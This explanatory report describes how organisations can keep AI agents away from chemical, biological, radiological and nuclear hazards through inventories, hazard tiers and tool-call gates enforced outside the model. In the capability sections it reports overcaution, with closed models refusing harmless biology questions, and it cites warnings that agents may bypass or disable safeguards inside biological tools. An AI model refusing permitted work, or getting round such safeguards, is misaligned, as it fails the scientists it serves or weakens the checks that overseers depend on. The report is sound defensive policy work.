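# Blocking AI agents' access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear information through tool-call policies

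## AI agents, tool calls and hazardous information

An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts over many steps by calling tools. The tools are mostly ordinary software, such as a literature search, a protein database, a program that runs code or a supplier's ordering page. A tool-call policy is a set of rules, enforced outside the model, that allows each call, blocks it or sends it to a person for review. Organisations write these policies to control costs and protect privacy, among other reasons. It is harder to use them to keep agents away from material that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

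Security specialists abbreviate "chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear" as CBRN. Chemical hazards are toxic substances, and biological hazards are disease-causing organisms and the toxins that living things produce. Radiological hazards come from radioactive material that someone could spread without a nuclear explosion, while nuclear hazards involve nuclear explosive devices and the materials in them. Much of the knowledge in all four fields is dual-use, meaning it is useful both for legitimate research and for causing harm. A vaccine developer and an attacker may want the same paper and run the same program. A policy that sorts tool calls by topic alone will therefore let some hazardous calls through (misses) and stop some legitimate work (false blocks). Tightening the rules usually reduces misses but increases false blocks.

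### One request, step by step

Suppose a food scientist wants a more heat-tolerant version of lactase, the enzyme used to make lactose-free milk. She asks an agent to find the relevant papers, fetch the enzyme's sequence from a public database, predict which small changes might make it more stable, and prepare a DNA order for the best candidate. None of this is hazardous, and most of what agents do in laboratories is similar.

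The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, sends the model her request and a list of the available tools. Each entry gives a tool's name, a short description and the arguments it takes, such as search terms. The model can only produce text and cannot open a database itself, so for the first step it produces a tool call, a short structured request that names the literature search and gives the search terms. The harness reads the call, runs the search using its own network connection and passwords, and adds the results to the conversation. The model then uses the extended conversation to produce the next call, for the enzyme's sequence. This repeats until the model produces an answer instead of a call, or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps.

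R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* distinguishes a chat interface, which lets a scientist talk to one piece of software, from an agent, which works across many under a single instruction. The magazine credits the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from the AI company Anthropic for connecting AI assistants to outside systems, with making such agents practical for business software. A shared format also helps policy writers, because one checking program can read calls to very different tools.

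The model never accesses the database directly. Ordinary software runs its tool calls, and that software can block a call however good the stated reasons are. A rule that checks only outgoing calls can miss a hazardous document returned by a harmless query. The calls also contain little information about their purpose. A food scientist's request for a sequence has the same form as anyone else's, and unless the engineers also pass along the conversation, a rule can use only the tool's name, the arguments and the user's record.

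### Five places for a block

Somebody who wanted to stop one of the lactase calls could do it at five points along this path.

| Place | Who controls it | What a block there can draw on | How it would stop the lactase request |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | The model's developer | The whole conversation | The model declines and produces no call |
| The gate | The organisation running the agent | Tool name, arguments, user's role, returned results | The call never reaches the tool |
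| The tool | Its maker or host | The input to that one program | The prediction program rejects the sequence |
| The data source | The database's owner | The record in question and the login | The database withholds the sequence |
| The user's account | The organisation or the service provider | Identity, stated purpose, approvals on file | The account has no ordering tool attached |

At the model level, blocking means that the model refuses a request, as its developer trained it to do. Developers often add a content classifier, a separate model that scans inputs or outputs and stops those it classifies as hazardous. Both can take the whole conversation into account, which no other point on the path does by default. Both also come with the model, so an organisation that changes supplier also changes these safeguards.

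The gate is the software between an agent and its tools that applies the policy. The organisation controls the rules, and a simple rule gives the same result every time the same call comes in. The gate only covers tool calls, so it cannot stop a model from writing out information it learned in training.

Checks inside the tools are attractive because a tool's maker knows best what it can do. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, cautions against relying on such checks alone. Citing recent experiments, it warns that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards inside individual biological tools, and it calls for coordination across models, harnesses, tools and the infrastructure they run on. Sharing responsibility would suit the Forum's members, who would otherwise carry most of it. But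 the technical concern is valid, because a check is easier to defend on a server that the tool's maker controls than in a copy on the user's machine.

Blocks at the data source have the widest reach because they apply to every agent and person who uses that database, including those whose employers have no policy. They do not restrict access to copies elsewhere. Account-level controls are the coarsest of the five and apply earliest, determining which tools a user can access before the model produces anything. Managed access is applied at this level, giving a sensitive tool or dataset only to users whose identity and purpose somebody has checked.

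### Information, capability and action

The papers in the lactase request are information. The prediction program is a capability, because it produces something that no existing document contains. The DNA order is an action, because it has effects outside the computer. A sensible policy treats the three differently, because blocking each one has a different effect.

Once an agent has read a document into the conversation, this cannot be undone, and the agent can summarise the document, translate it or pass it to another tool. Blocking one route to a paper does very little to restrict access if the same paper is on the open web. Rules about documents are useful mainly where access is already limited, such as for unpublished results, internal files and datasets whose owners have withheld part of the contents.

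For capabilities, the relevant unit is the program together with its input. In biology, such a program is usually called a "biological tool", meaning specialised software, often an AI model trained on biological data, that predicts, analyses or designs biological molecules. Most of these programs are of little use to an attacker. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) set aside software that only displays, annotates or analyses what already exists. They are concerned with tools that predict or generate, since those can shorten design work and reduce the expertise it takes. The risk from these tools also depends on the input, because the same software may accept a milk enzyme or something much more dangerous.

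Actions are the easiest of the three to supervise. Orders and laboratory runs are rarer than searches, cost money and leave a record, so a person can review each one without halting the agent's work. Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance, a life-sciences industry group, told R&D World that pharmaceutical companies are converging on a hard rule requiring human review between a model and any external system that matters.

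*A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes an experiment that shows how far an agent can go with tools and a robotic laboratory. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to the laboratory, where it helped design more than 36,000 small experiments on producing a harmless fluorescent protein. People chose the goal and set the limits, GPT-5 worked out the details of the experiments, and robots carried them out. The cost fell to $422 per gram, compared with $698 in the best earlier report. The biggest improvement came in the round in which GPT-5 gained internet access, a computer and data-analysis tools, but the team also improved its materials in that round, so it is not known how much of the gain came from the tools.

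AutoDNA is a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments, though people still do much of the work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, points out that humans built it, prepared its chemicals and stepped in when equipment failed. Turner adds that the AutoDNA paper does not establish that novices could do dangerous work with such a system. The AutoDNA paper does suggest that the equipment can supply expertise that the person making the request lacks.

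The position paper *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* (2026) bases its argument on the distinction between "informational assistance" and "executable scientific agency", which it says debates about AI and biological weapons conflate. It argues that agents are good at planning and coordinating but still poor at hands-on work and open-ended troubleshooting. They therefore help some actors far more than others, especially well-funded groups that can pair an agent with automated equipment. If that is right, tools that connect to machines and suppliers deserve the strictest rules. However, the paper's assessment of agents' weaknesses describes the systems of 2026 and may soon be out of date.

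The line between a document and a capability is also unclear in the common case of an agent that can write and run code, because the agent may turn the method in a published paper into a working program. A policy that covers only named scientific tools and leaves a general code tool open therefore misses part of what it was meant to cover.

### What agents add to the danger

There is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological-weapons project, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*. The concern is what agents could help people do. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief divides that concern into two parts.

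Agents may lower the barriers to entry by reducing the expertise a user needs. Many biological tools are awkward to use because a person has to choose the right one for the problem, format the input correctly, work from a command line, interpret technical output and connect several programs. An agent can take over some or all of this work without any new science. Agents may also increase the maximum possible harm by helping experts design and optimise things that would be impractical by hand.

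The two risks, a lower barrier for novices and a higher ceiling for experts, call for rather different policies. A novice who depends on the agent to find and run a program has few alternatives when the policy blocks the tool call. An expert can often run the same program without an agent, so the block may cause little more than delay and inconvenience. Refusing access to a tool that exists only on a controlled server stops both. The brief describes its findings as preliminary and based largely on conversations with experts. Some direct testing supports the lower barrier, but most of what the brief lists under the higher ceiling is still only a possibility.

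In the RAND study, Lee and colleagues built agents on seven models from early 2026. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 were closed, meaning users can reach them only through a service the developer controls. DeepSeek v4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6 were open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify outside the developer's control.

The first test, on choosing a tool, had 61 questions. Of these, 32 asked directly which program performs a given function, and 29 were scenarios describing a design goal with some degree of risk. Each question appeared once with a list of 53 tools and once without a list. The agents could search the web, and every model answered the full set three times. Many models scored at or near 80% on the direct questions, but all of them did worse on the scenarios, with many scores between roughly 30% and 70%.

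Agents scored lower on the realistic scenarios, but that does not quite show that realism caused the drop. The scenarios were separate questions, not the plain ones with added context, so they may have been harder. Some of the lost points were denials, which the study defines as any case where the model refused or a content filter intervened. But scores also fell for models that answered nearly every question, so denials cannot explain the whole drop.

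The second test asked agents to operate two specialised tools. Most agents could do at least some of the tasks, but few could do them every time, and many failures resulted from a single data-handling error. Giving the agents more biological background did not reliably help. The researchers made the tasks easier by installing the software beforehand, but each agent got only one prompt and no human help afterwards. Lee and colleagues expect the lack of human help to make their results an underestimate of the risk. They did not check whether any design would work in a laboratory. The study measured what agents can do on their own, but it had no human comparison group, so it does not show how much they would help a given person.

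The denials may be the most useful finding for policy writers. Closed models frequently turned down requests, especially where the biology looked sensitive, and open-weight models did so much less often. An organisation that moves its agent from a closed model to an open-weight one could therefore lose a layer of protection even if its tools, passwords and accounts stay the same. The closed models' caution also had a drawback. Claude Opus 4.7 denied enough of the plain questions, which had no harmful context, to pull its score below the others, and some of those denials look like false blocks.

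### What information alone achieves

There is still a large gap between choosing the right program and getting a result in the laboratory, and the best evidence on that gap comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the ordinary internet, and one could also use the leading mid-2025 language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. Participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, on five tasks that together model a demanding piece of virus research.

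The researchers chose completion of the three core tasks as their main measure in advance. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The difference is well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759), and no individual task showed a significant difference either.

That result is weaker evidence of no effect than it sounds. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they later pooled all five tasks, they estimated that the models raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. People with models also tended to get further before they stopped, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps.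 Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, describes a positive trend that was not statistically significant. That seems a fair reading, as long as it isn't given too much weight.

The trial is more informative about the value of information alone. Both groups had search engines, public databases, online textbooks and videos, as well as a stocked laboratory, so they did not need to buy anything. More than nine in ten people in each group still failed to complete the core tasks. Access to documents was therefore not what held these beginners back, and a policy that only kept public papers away from an agent would have withheld information that the whole comparison group already had. The trial does not weaken the case for protecting restricted collections, because it involved no restricted material and no experts, who can do much more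 with a document.

A lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people pick up by doing the work and watching others do it, may partly explain why the beginners struggled. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which fits that explanation. Incorrect advice from the models may also have contributed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, reanalysed the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks for one of the core tasks. Only 29 of the 77 people in the language-model group had taken a workable plan into the hands-on stage, and 12 of those (about 41%) succeeded. Many of the rest had gone wrong earlier, in a step done entirely on a computer, where the models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues say they cannot rule out that those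 people would have failed at the bench anyway. They also found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes.

A new trial could therefore come out differently. No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to be public, and the available evidence is indirect. Language models already help novices substantially with computer-based work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, across eight sets of tasks. The models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices sometimes limited the results. An agent that plans its own steps depends less on how well its user asks.

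Test scores are an imperfect guide to how useful a model is in the laboratory, however. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that by early 2025, before the laboratory trial began, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. The trial's participants got nothing like that advantage from their models. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave newer agents the records of 20 real laboratory projects and asked them to choose the next experiment. The best performers, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met only about 41% of the grading criteria. This is a company's own benchmark with one run per task, and it covers drug discovery and genomics, so it provides little direct evidence about misuse. It does suggest that choosing what to do next remains difficult even for agents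 that interpret past results well.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate what happens once people build further tools on top of the models, which is the situation a tool-call policy has to address. Participants in the trial had to copy advice out of a chat window and act on it themselves. An agent that can run an analysis, check it against a database and try again would get past some of the obstacles that stopped participants at the computer. The obstacles at the lab bench would remain unless somebody also gave the agent a way to place orders and run a laboratory.

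## Listing an agent's tools and data sources and sorting them by hazard

An organisation needs to know what its agent can reach before it can judge what the agent might contribute to a hazardous project. The first step is therefore to list every tool, data source and connector (software that links the agent to an outside system, such as a shared drive). Each entry needs a description of what the item returns or does, a tier that sets how strict its rules will be, an owner and a review date.

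### Making the list

The harness's configuration files are the best starting point because they show which tools the model receives. Asking staff what they use gives a shorter and less reliable list. *Agentao* (2026), which describes a harness that applies rules to each call, covers the forms a tool can take. Tools can be built in or added through plugins or a shared protocol. They can also be "skills", which are packaged instructions for a particular job, or sub-agents, to which the main agent can hand work. A sub-agent may look like a single tool in the configuration but have its own search engine and code runner. Whoever compiles the list has to open each connector and sub-agent, record the tools and data sources it gives access to, and repeat this until nothing new turns up.

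Logins also need to be listed and sorted by hazard, since one login may open several collections with very different contents. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) proposes a standard for governing agents' access to tools, under which an agent can fetch a list of the tools its login permits, with a risk tier and a confirmation rule for each. This saves work, but each list covers only what that login permits, so an organisation has to collect one for every login.

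The list of an agent's tools will probably get longer. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reports that Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, expects agents to call a suite of narrow biological tools to answer one query.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a standard record that an operator can mostly copy for each entry. It lists the tool's name, subject area, origin and risk level, and whether the tool needs approval. It also classes the tool as one that reads, writes or "commits", which means making changes that are irreversible or reach beyond the user's own area. However, the record describes a tool's output mainly by its format, which is not enough for CBRN hazards. Each entry also needs a line in plain words giving the most hazardous thing a successful call could plausibly return or do. For a literature search, that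 might be "a published paper with dual-use methods". For an old shared drive, the entry may be "unknown", and it is better to learn that before an agent starts reading the drive.

The owner should be a named person who knows what the source contains and has the authority to disconnect it, usually a scientist for a dataset and an engineer for a connector. "The IT department" is not a good entry, because no one person will be watching for changes to the contents.

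An agent's tools and data sources change over time. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) points out that agents may discover tools while running and that suppliers may update or withdraw them, so it calls for someone to approve and classify each tool before use. A default-deny rule, which blocks anything not explicitly allowed, has the same effect because a newly discovered tool stays blocked until it has a hazard tier. Scheduled reviews catch slower changes, such as a supplier adding a design function to a program that previously only did analysis. A new version should trigger a review whatever the date.

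### What to sort by

Most general schemes rank agents' tools by their side effects. In *OpenPort Protocol*, low-risk tools are typically read-only or easy to reverse. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* (2026) uses five levels and reserves the lowest for read-only tools without side effects. This approach works for office software, where the worst outcome may be a deleted database or an email to the wrong person, but it works badly for hazardous information, which an agent can get from a document just by reading it. Both schemes make some allowance for this. *OpenPort Protocol* counts bulk exports as high risk, and the five-level scheme puts access to sensitive data in the middle, but these rules seem meant mainly for private and business data.

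A CBRN tier needs its own criteria, and the first is how specific the content is. A textbook chapter on how viruses spread is less hazardous than a laboratory's unpublished results on one virus. The tier should be stricter the more closely the material concerns a particular hazard and the less a reader would have to add before acting on it.

The second criterion is whether the tool retrieves something that exists or designs something new. The Frontier Model Forum's brief focuses on tools that contribute to design, engineering, optimisation and experimental planning, and leaves out many that only classify, interpret or check quality. The Forum also warns that combining agents with biological tools may create capabilities that evaluating either alone would miss. An inventory can therefore flag combinations. A design program and an ordering system may each belong in a moderate tier, but an account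 with access to both deserves further review.

The third factor is availability, or how easily the user could get the same thing elsewhere. Operators may overestimate it. A free program that takes a specialist two days to install is hardly available to a beginner, and an agent that installs and runs it removes that obstacle. Operators should judge availability by whether the particular user could get the same result without the agent.

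The last criterion is the value of legitimate use. A group that studies influenza needs influenza data every day, and false blocks would seriously disrupt its work. That is a good reason to set up managed access but not to lower the tier, because the most useful hazardous tools would then have the weakest rules.

Three tiers are enough for most organisations. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) sorts 15 ordinary office permissions into default permit, grant with justification and default deny. Permissions in the same subject category can fall into different tiers. For example, reading an uploaded file is default permit, while exporting a file requires justification. The same should hold for CBRN tools, because a label such as "biology" or "chemistry" is a poor guide to how dangerous a tool is.

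The three tiers are Open (the agent may call the tool freely), Conditional (it may call the tool within stated limits) and Locked (it may call the tool only if a named person has approved the use). A reviewer can first set a provisional tier based on specificity and design, then lower it one step if a block would withhold nothing from the user. The reviewer considers legitimate value last, to decide who gets exceptions. If nobody knows what a source contains, the stricter tier applies until the owner finds out.

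### Testing the Biosecurity Data Levels

Two recent schemes for biology might spare an operator some of this work. The first, from *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sorts data on disease-causing organisms into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by what an AI model could learn from them in training. As early evidence that this matters, the paper cites two large biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, which did worse on virus-related tasks when their developers left certain virus data out of the training set.

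| Level | Kind of data | Proposed access control |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not named below, which is the vast majority of biological data | None, with optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access |
| BDL-2 | Certain traits of virus families likely to cause pandemics in animals | Accreditation of the user's identity |
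| BDL-3 | Certain traits of virus families likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Variants with enhanced traits, from families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening before access |

Suppose a hospital research group wants to assign BDLs to three of its datasets. Measurements of gene activity in human tumours are clearly BDL-0. A folder of virus genomes from patient samples is at least BDL-1. The third dataset links changes in a virus to laboratory measurements, and a virologist would have to judge whether it is BDL-2, 3 or 4, depending on the virus family and the trait. The definitions depend on what a model is "reasonably anticipated" to learn from the data, a phrase that Bloomfield and colleagues criticise as too vague in existing US research rules. They acknowledge that their own definitions are preliminary and need much more work to become objective.

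The scheme also covers less than its name suggests. All the data types it names concern viruses, so data on bacteria and toxins fall into BDL-0 by default, which does not mean they have been found harmless. The proposed rules would apply only to newly created data, not to existing public collections. An operator who put every virus sequence in the Conditional tier would therefore be restricting material that anyone can download.

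Training a model takes thousands of records, whereas an agent answering a question may look up one. For the lower levels, it therefore makes sense to apply the BDL to bulk downloads and treat single lookups more leniently. Bloomfield and colleagues say the levels will need revision if future models can learn the same things from large amounts of plain sequence data. They also recommend lifting the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant ongoing outbreak. A hospital would need such data most during an outbreak, so its inventory should list who can change a tier in an emergency.

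Operators can use the levels now as a shared vocabulary and for a quick first sort. With them, operators will be able to identify most of the data that need no restriction and decide which of the rest to take to an expert.

### Testing the Global Risk Index

The second scheme, which covers tools, is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe in September 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) outlines the method. The researchers defined eight categories, including protein engineering, small-molecule design and experimental automation, and found 1,131 tools. They selected 57 for full assessment, scored each on its misuse-relevant capabilities and on its maturity and availability, and combined the scores.

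RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rated 13 of the 57 tools "Red", indicating high concern, and 15 "Amber", indicating a need for case-by-case assessment. The other 29 needed no immediate action. Since about half of even the most advanced biological AI tools gave no reason for urgent concern, an operator who locks every tool in this field will cause many false blocks. These proportions do not carry over to the more than 1,000 tools that the researchers did not assess, because the researchers chose the 57 from the state of the art.

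An operator cannot look up its own tools in the index, because the index does not name the tools it assessed. Manlangit, Hau Sorensen and colleagues (2026) note this in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* and interpret it as a deliberate choice to avoid helping people who want to misuse the tools. That seems reasonable, but it leaves the hospital not knowing how hazardous its own tools are.

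The index also covers tools at only one point in time. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, and the field has changed since. RAND describes existing assessments as mostly static and is building the Risk Index Observatory to update them continuously. It plans a public website with summaries, more detailed assessments for governments, and a calculator for developers to estimate their own tools' risk. The calculator would help operators mainly if developers shared the results with them.

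Operators can borrow the method today. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a paper for the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, adapts the index's misuse scenarios into guidance for developers with four risk levels. An example of level 1, the lowest, is a model that predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules. Level 2 might include a broad model trained on many kinds of sequences but not validated in the laboratory. The level 3 example is a design tool for one virus commonly used as a carrier in gene therapy, and the tool is unlikely to work for other viruses. Level 4 is for models that combine data on high-risk pathogens with new laboratory results. Three factors can raise a tool's level: new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and usefulness across many organisms.

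A hospital might, for example, rent a protein-design service that can produce new designs and works for proteins from many organisms. Both factors raise the service's level, but it also closely resembles the example for level 2, so two careful people could disagree on whether it belongs at level 2 or level 3. Carter and Butchello say that best practice for assigning levels is not yet established and that many developers lack the expertise for a full assessment. An operator usually knows even less, because it may never have seen the training data. The practical course is to ask the supplier for its own assessment, record the answer, and treat a refusal as a reason for caution.

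Carter and Butchello also ask less of people who use a model through a hosted service than of those who download the whole model, because the host keeps control of the safeguards. An inventory should therefore list the hosted service and a local copy of the same model separately.

Availability is the one criterion that an operator should treat differently from the index. A government assessing which tools are dangerous should worry more about a capable tool if it is widely available, but an operator's block achieves less when people can easily get the tool elsewhere. A dangerous program that anyone can download may therefore rank high in the index even though an operator's block would do little to stop experts.

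### Chemical, nuclear and radiological material

Both schemes are for biology, although the index's category for small-molecule design covers part of chemistry. There appears to be no comparable public scheme for sorting chemical, nuclear or radiological software and datasets by what they would add to an agent's capabilities. These fields have much older lists and laws, which an operator can use to varying degrees.

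Chemistry has the clearest public list. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts toxic chemicals and their ingredients into three schedules. Schedule 1 substances have few or no peaceful uses, Schedule 2 substances pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 substances in large quantities. An operator can use software to flag any record or order that involves a scheduled substance. Some entries define whole families of chemicals by their structure, so the software has to compare structures as well as names.

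The schedules are meant to regulate production and trade, so they do not grade documents, datasets or design programs. The treaty also counts any toxic chemical as a weapon if somebody intends to use it as one, whether or not it is on a schedule. A match is therefore a good reason to review a call, but a call without a match may still be hazardous.

Nuclear technology differs because the law controls the information itself. The US Atomic Energy Act defines a class of information called Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of the special materials in them. The US government treats this information as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private person produced it. Trained officials have already sorted this information, and no organisation should connect an ordinary agent to a system that holds classified material. The operator's task is to sort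 unclassified technology that is under export control. US rules can treat giving such technology to a foreign national as an export even when both parties are in the United States. The inventory should therefore record any export restrictions that came with a program or dataset, since an agent could pass the contents to a colleague who lacks permission. This can affect hospitals too, because some programs that simulate radiation for treatment planning come with export conditions.

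Radiological controls focus on the material. The International Atomic Energy Agency sorts radioactive sources into five categories by the harm they could cause if managed unsafely, and national regulators license their holders. The physics is in textbooks, but a hospital holds some sensitive information, such as where its sources are and how it guards them. US rules already require holders of the larger quantities to limit access to their security plans. An agent that can search the facilities department's files may have access to those plans even if no one intended it to.

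In biology, most of the literature and sequence data are open, and the long-standing rules mostly cover organisms and toxins. The United States keeps a public list of dangerous biological agents and toxins and regulates who may possess them. Some databases set conditions for access. Carter and Butchello mention GISAID, a collection of influenza and other virus data, which requires an institutional email address and agreement to its terms. Design tools fall largely outside these arrangements. Manlangit and colleagues reviewed 18 US and British laws, policies and guidance documents and found no enforceable control on AI-generated protein designs that applies before somebody makes the physical material. Their review was a hackathon project without independent legal review, so it is only an indication. It does fit the general picture, in which biologists have to do more of the sorting themselves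 than chemists and nuclear engineers, who can start from official lists.

### An example from a hospital

The inventory below is for an invented hospital research group that studies infections and uses one agent for searching, analysis and purchasing. It covers only CBRN hazards. Patient privacy needs its own column, because a file that poses no CBRN hazard can still contain highly sensitive patient data.

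| Tool | What it returns or does | Tier | Main reason | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literature search | Published papers and abstracts | Open | Users can read the same papers without the agent | Librarian |
| Chemical safety database | Handling, exposure and first-aid information | Open | Public, and staff need it to work safely | Laboratory manager |
| Protein-structure prediction service | The likely shape of a given protein | Open | Predicts but does not design, and has many harmless uses | Senior biologist |
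| General web search | Any public page or file | Conditional | Very broad, so nobody can sort its contents in advance | Research engineer |
| Code runner, without internet access | Results of programs the agent writes | Conditional | Can do the work of many other tools | Research engineer |
| Hosted protein-design service | New protein sequences | Conditional | Produces new designs, and the hazard depends on the input | Senior biologist |
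| Group's shared drive | Notes, drafts and unpublished results | Conditional | Mixed contents that nobody has fully sorted | Head of the group |
| Controlled-access virus dataset | Laboratory measurements on virus variants | Locked | Specific, and not available elsewhere | Virologist |
| Radiation-safety files | Locations of sources and security arrangements | Locked | Specific to this site, with no research use | Radiation safety officer |
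| Ordering system | Purchases of DNA, chemicals and equipment | Locked | Has effects outside the computer | Purchasing manager |

Several of these placements could have been different. The literature search will sometimes return a paper with dual-use methods, so it might be Conditional if judged only by how specific its results are. It is placed one step lower because blocking it would not keep anything from a user with a browser. The protein-design service stays at its level, even though free alternatives exist, because many members of the group could not run them themselves.

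The shared drive is the least satisfactory entry. It is Conditional only because the agent's access is limited to a few folders that the head of the group has checked. The rest of the drive stays Locked under the rule for unknown contents. Once somebody has sorted the drive, it should be split into several entries. The virus dataset may well be the group's most valuable source, and the people who work on it will need managed access. Locked means only that having an account is not enough to open the dataset through the agent.

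The tier can also determine how often the group reviews a tool, with the most frequent checks on tools where a mistake would do the most harm. The group might check Open tools once a year, Conditional tools every six months and Locked tools every three months, with an extra check whenever a tool's version, supplier or login changes. No published evidence supports these particular intervals.

### Misleading names and forgotten general tools

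The quickest way to fill in the tier column is to go by the tools' names, but this easily leads to mistakes. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how agents use tools, sorted 968 tools into three risk tiers by keyword. It put "run-code" in the medium tier and "python_exec" in the high tier, although both names suggest a tool that runs code. The study describes its scheme as heuristic, and such mistakes may matter little for its purpose, but in an access policy they would put the same capability under two different sets of rules.

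Tool descriptions help with sorting, but the supplier writes them. *RATION* (2026), a proposal for risk-based access control, uses a language model to classify each tool as one that reads, writes or executes, based on its name, description and parameters. *Risk-Aware Reranking for Agentic Tool Retrieval* uses three language models to label each tool from its name and description. Neither step includes checking what the tool returns. Broad labels can also hide specialised tools. Manlangit and colleagues counted protein-engineering models in a public database, but their count left out some influential ones that the database listed under "general purpose". The owner can classify tools more reliably by running a few harmless calls, perhaps on the milk enzyme from the earlier example, and recording what comes back.

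The other common error is to leave general search and code execution off the list, or to put them in the lowest tier because they seem ordinary. In *Beyond the Black Box*, 920 of the 968 tools (about 95%) were in the low tier, which covers search, retrieval and lookup. That is sensible if the concern is damage to files, but it means the tools that return the most hazardous information are also in the low tier.

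A code runner should be in the same tier as the most hazardous thing it can reach. Zakaria reports that over 60% of the tools in the index's highest-concern group are open source, and according to Transformer, most biological design tools lack guardrails. Lee and colleagues found that agents can often pick the right program for a job, so an agent with a code runner and an open internet connection may be able to find, install and run a program that the inventory lists as Locked. The hospital's code runner is Conditional only because it has no internet access and a fixed set of installed software. If an engineer connects it to the internet, its entry should change to Locked the same day.

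The same rule would lock web search, which nearly everyone needs, because some hazardous material is public. The availability criterion matters more here, since users can search the web themselves. Classifying web search as conditional is a compromise, and it is hard to restrict such a broad tool without also blocking a lot of ordinary work.

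## Writing the rules and enforcing them outside the model

The hospital group's inventory lists its protein-design service as Conditional, but the label has no effect until somebody writes down the conditions and installs software, called the gate, that checks them on every call. A rule can use only the information the gate has when a call arrives, so this section traces one call before comparing ways of writing rules.

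### One call at the gate

Suppose a biologist in the group asks the agent to design a more heat-tolerant lactase, the milk enzyme from the earlier example. Before the model produces any call, the harness requests a list of tools to show it. The gate looks up the biologist's role and returns only the tools for that role.

The model then produces a call to the protein-design service, with lactase as the input. The gate reads the tool's name and arguments and combines them with the user's role, the tool's hazard tier and any approvals on file. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a gate that takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's statements, so an agent cannot unlock a tool by asserting that somebody approved it. A CBRN policy has to be stricter. It should take the user's role from her login, because a typed claim to be a virologist proves nothing.

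The gate allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for review until a named person approves it. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) adds a fourth outcome, in which the gate alters the call or its result, for example by deleting a password from a tool's output. This works for passwords because software can recognise their format. Dangerous CBRN passages have no standard format, so withholding the whole record is usually safer.

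If the call goes ahead, the result passes back through the gate before reaching the model, so the gate can still withhold it. This check is simple if the data's owner has labelled the restricted records, but very hard otherwise.

The gate also writes a log entry. Sigdel and Baral's format records the decision, the rules behind it, the reason and a suggested fix, along with identifiers that link the entry to the original call. An entry for the lactase call might look like this:

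```
time        14:05:12
user        B. Osei (role: protein engineer)
tool        protein_design (tier: Conditional)
arguments   input: record 1042, lactase
decision    ALLOW under rule 2, policy version 1
result      file 7731, no restricted label
```

The log entry identifies the result by file number and omits its contents. A log with the full text of everything the agent read would itself be a sensitive collection, and more people would probably have access to it than to the original sources.

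Finally, the gate sends a message back to the agent. After an allowed call, the message is just the result. After a block, the NOMOS gate returns an error that names the rule and quotes the clause of the written policy behind it. *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail, returning the argument that failed and the code of the check it failed. Such detail can help an agent correct an honest mistake. On long office tasks, agents got past 84% of Sapien's blocks within one retry, though on shorter tasks an allowed call followed only 17 of 54 blocks. The same detail would also help somebody probing the rules, so for Locked tools the message can give just the rule number and a person to contact, and leave the rest in the log.

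### What an instruction in the prompt achieves

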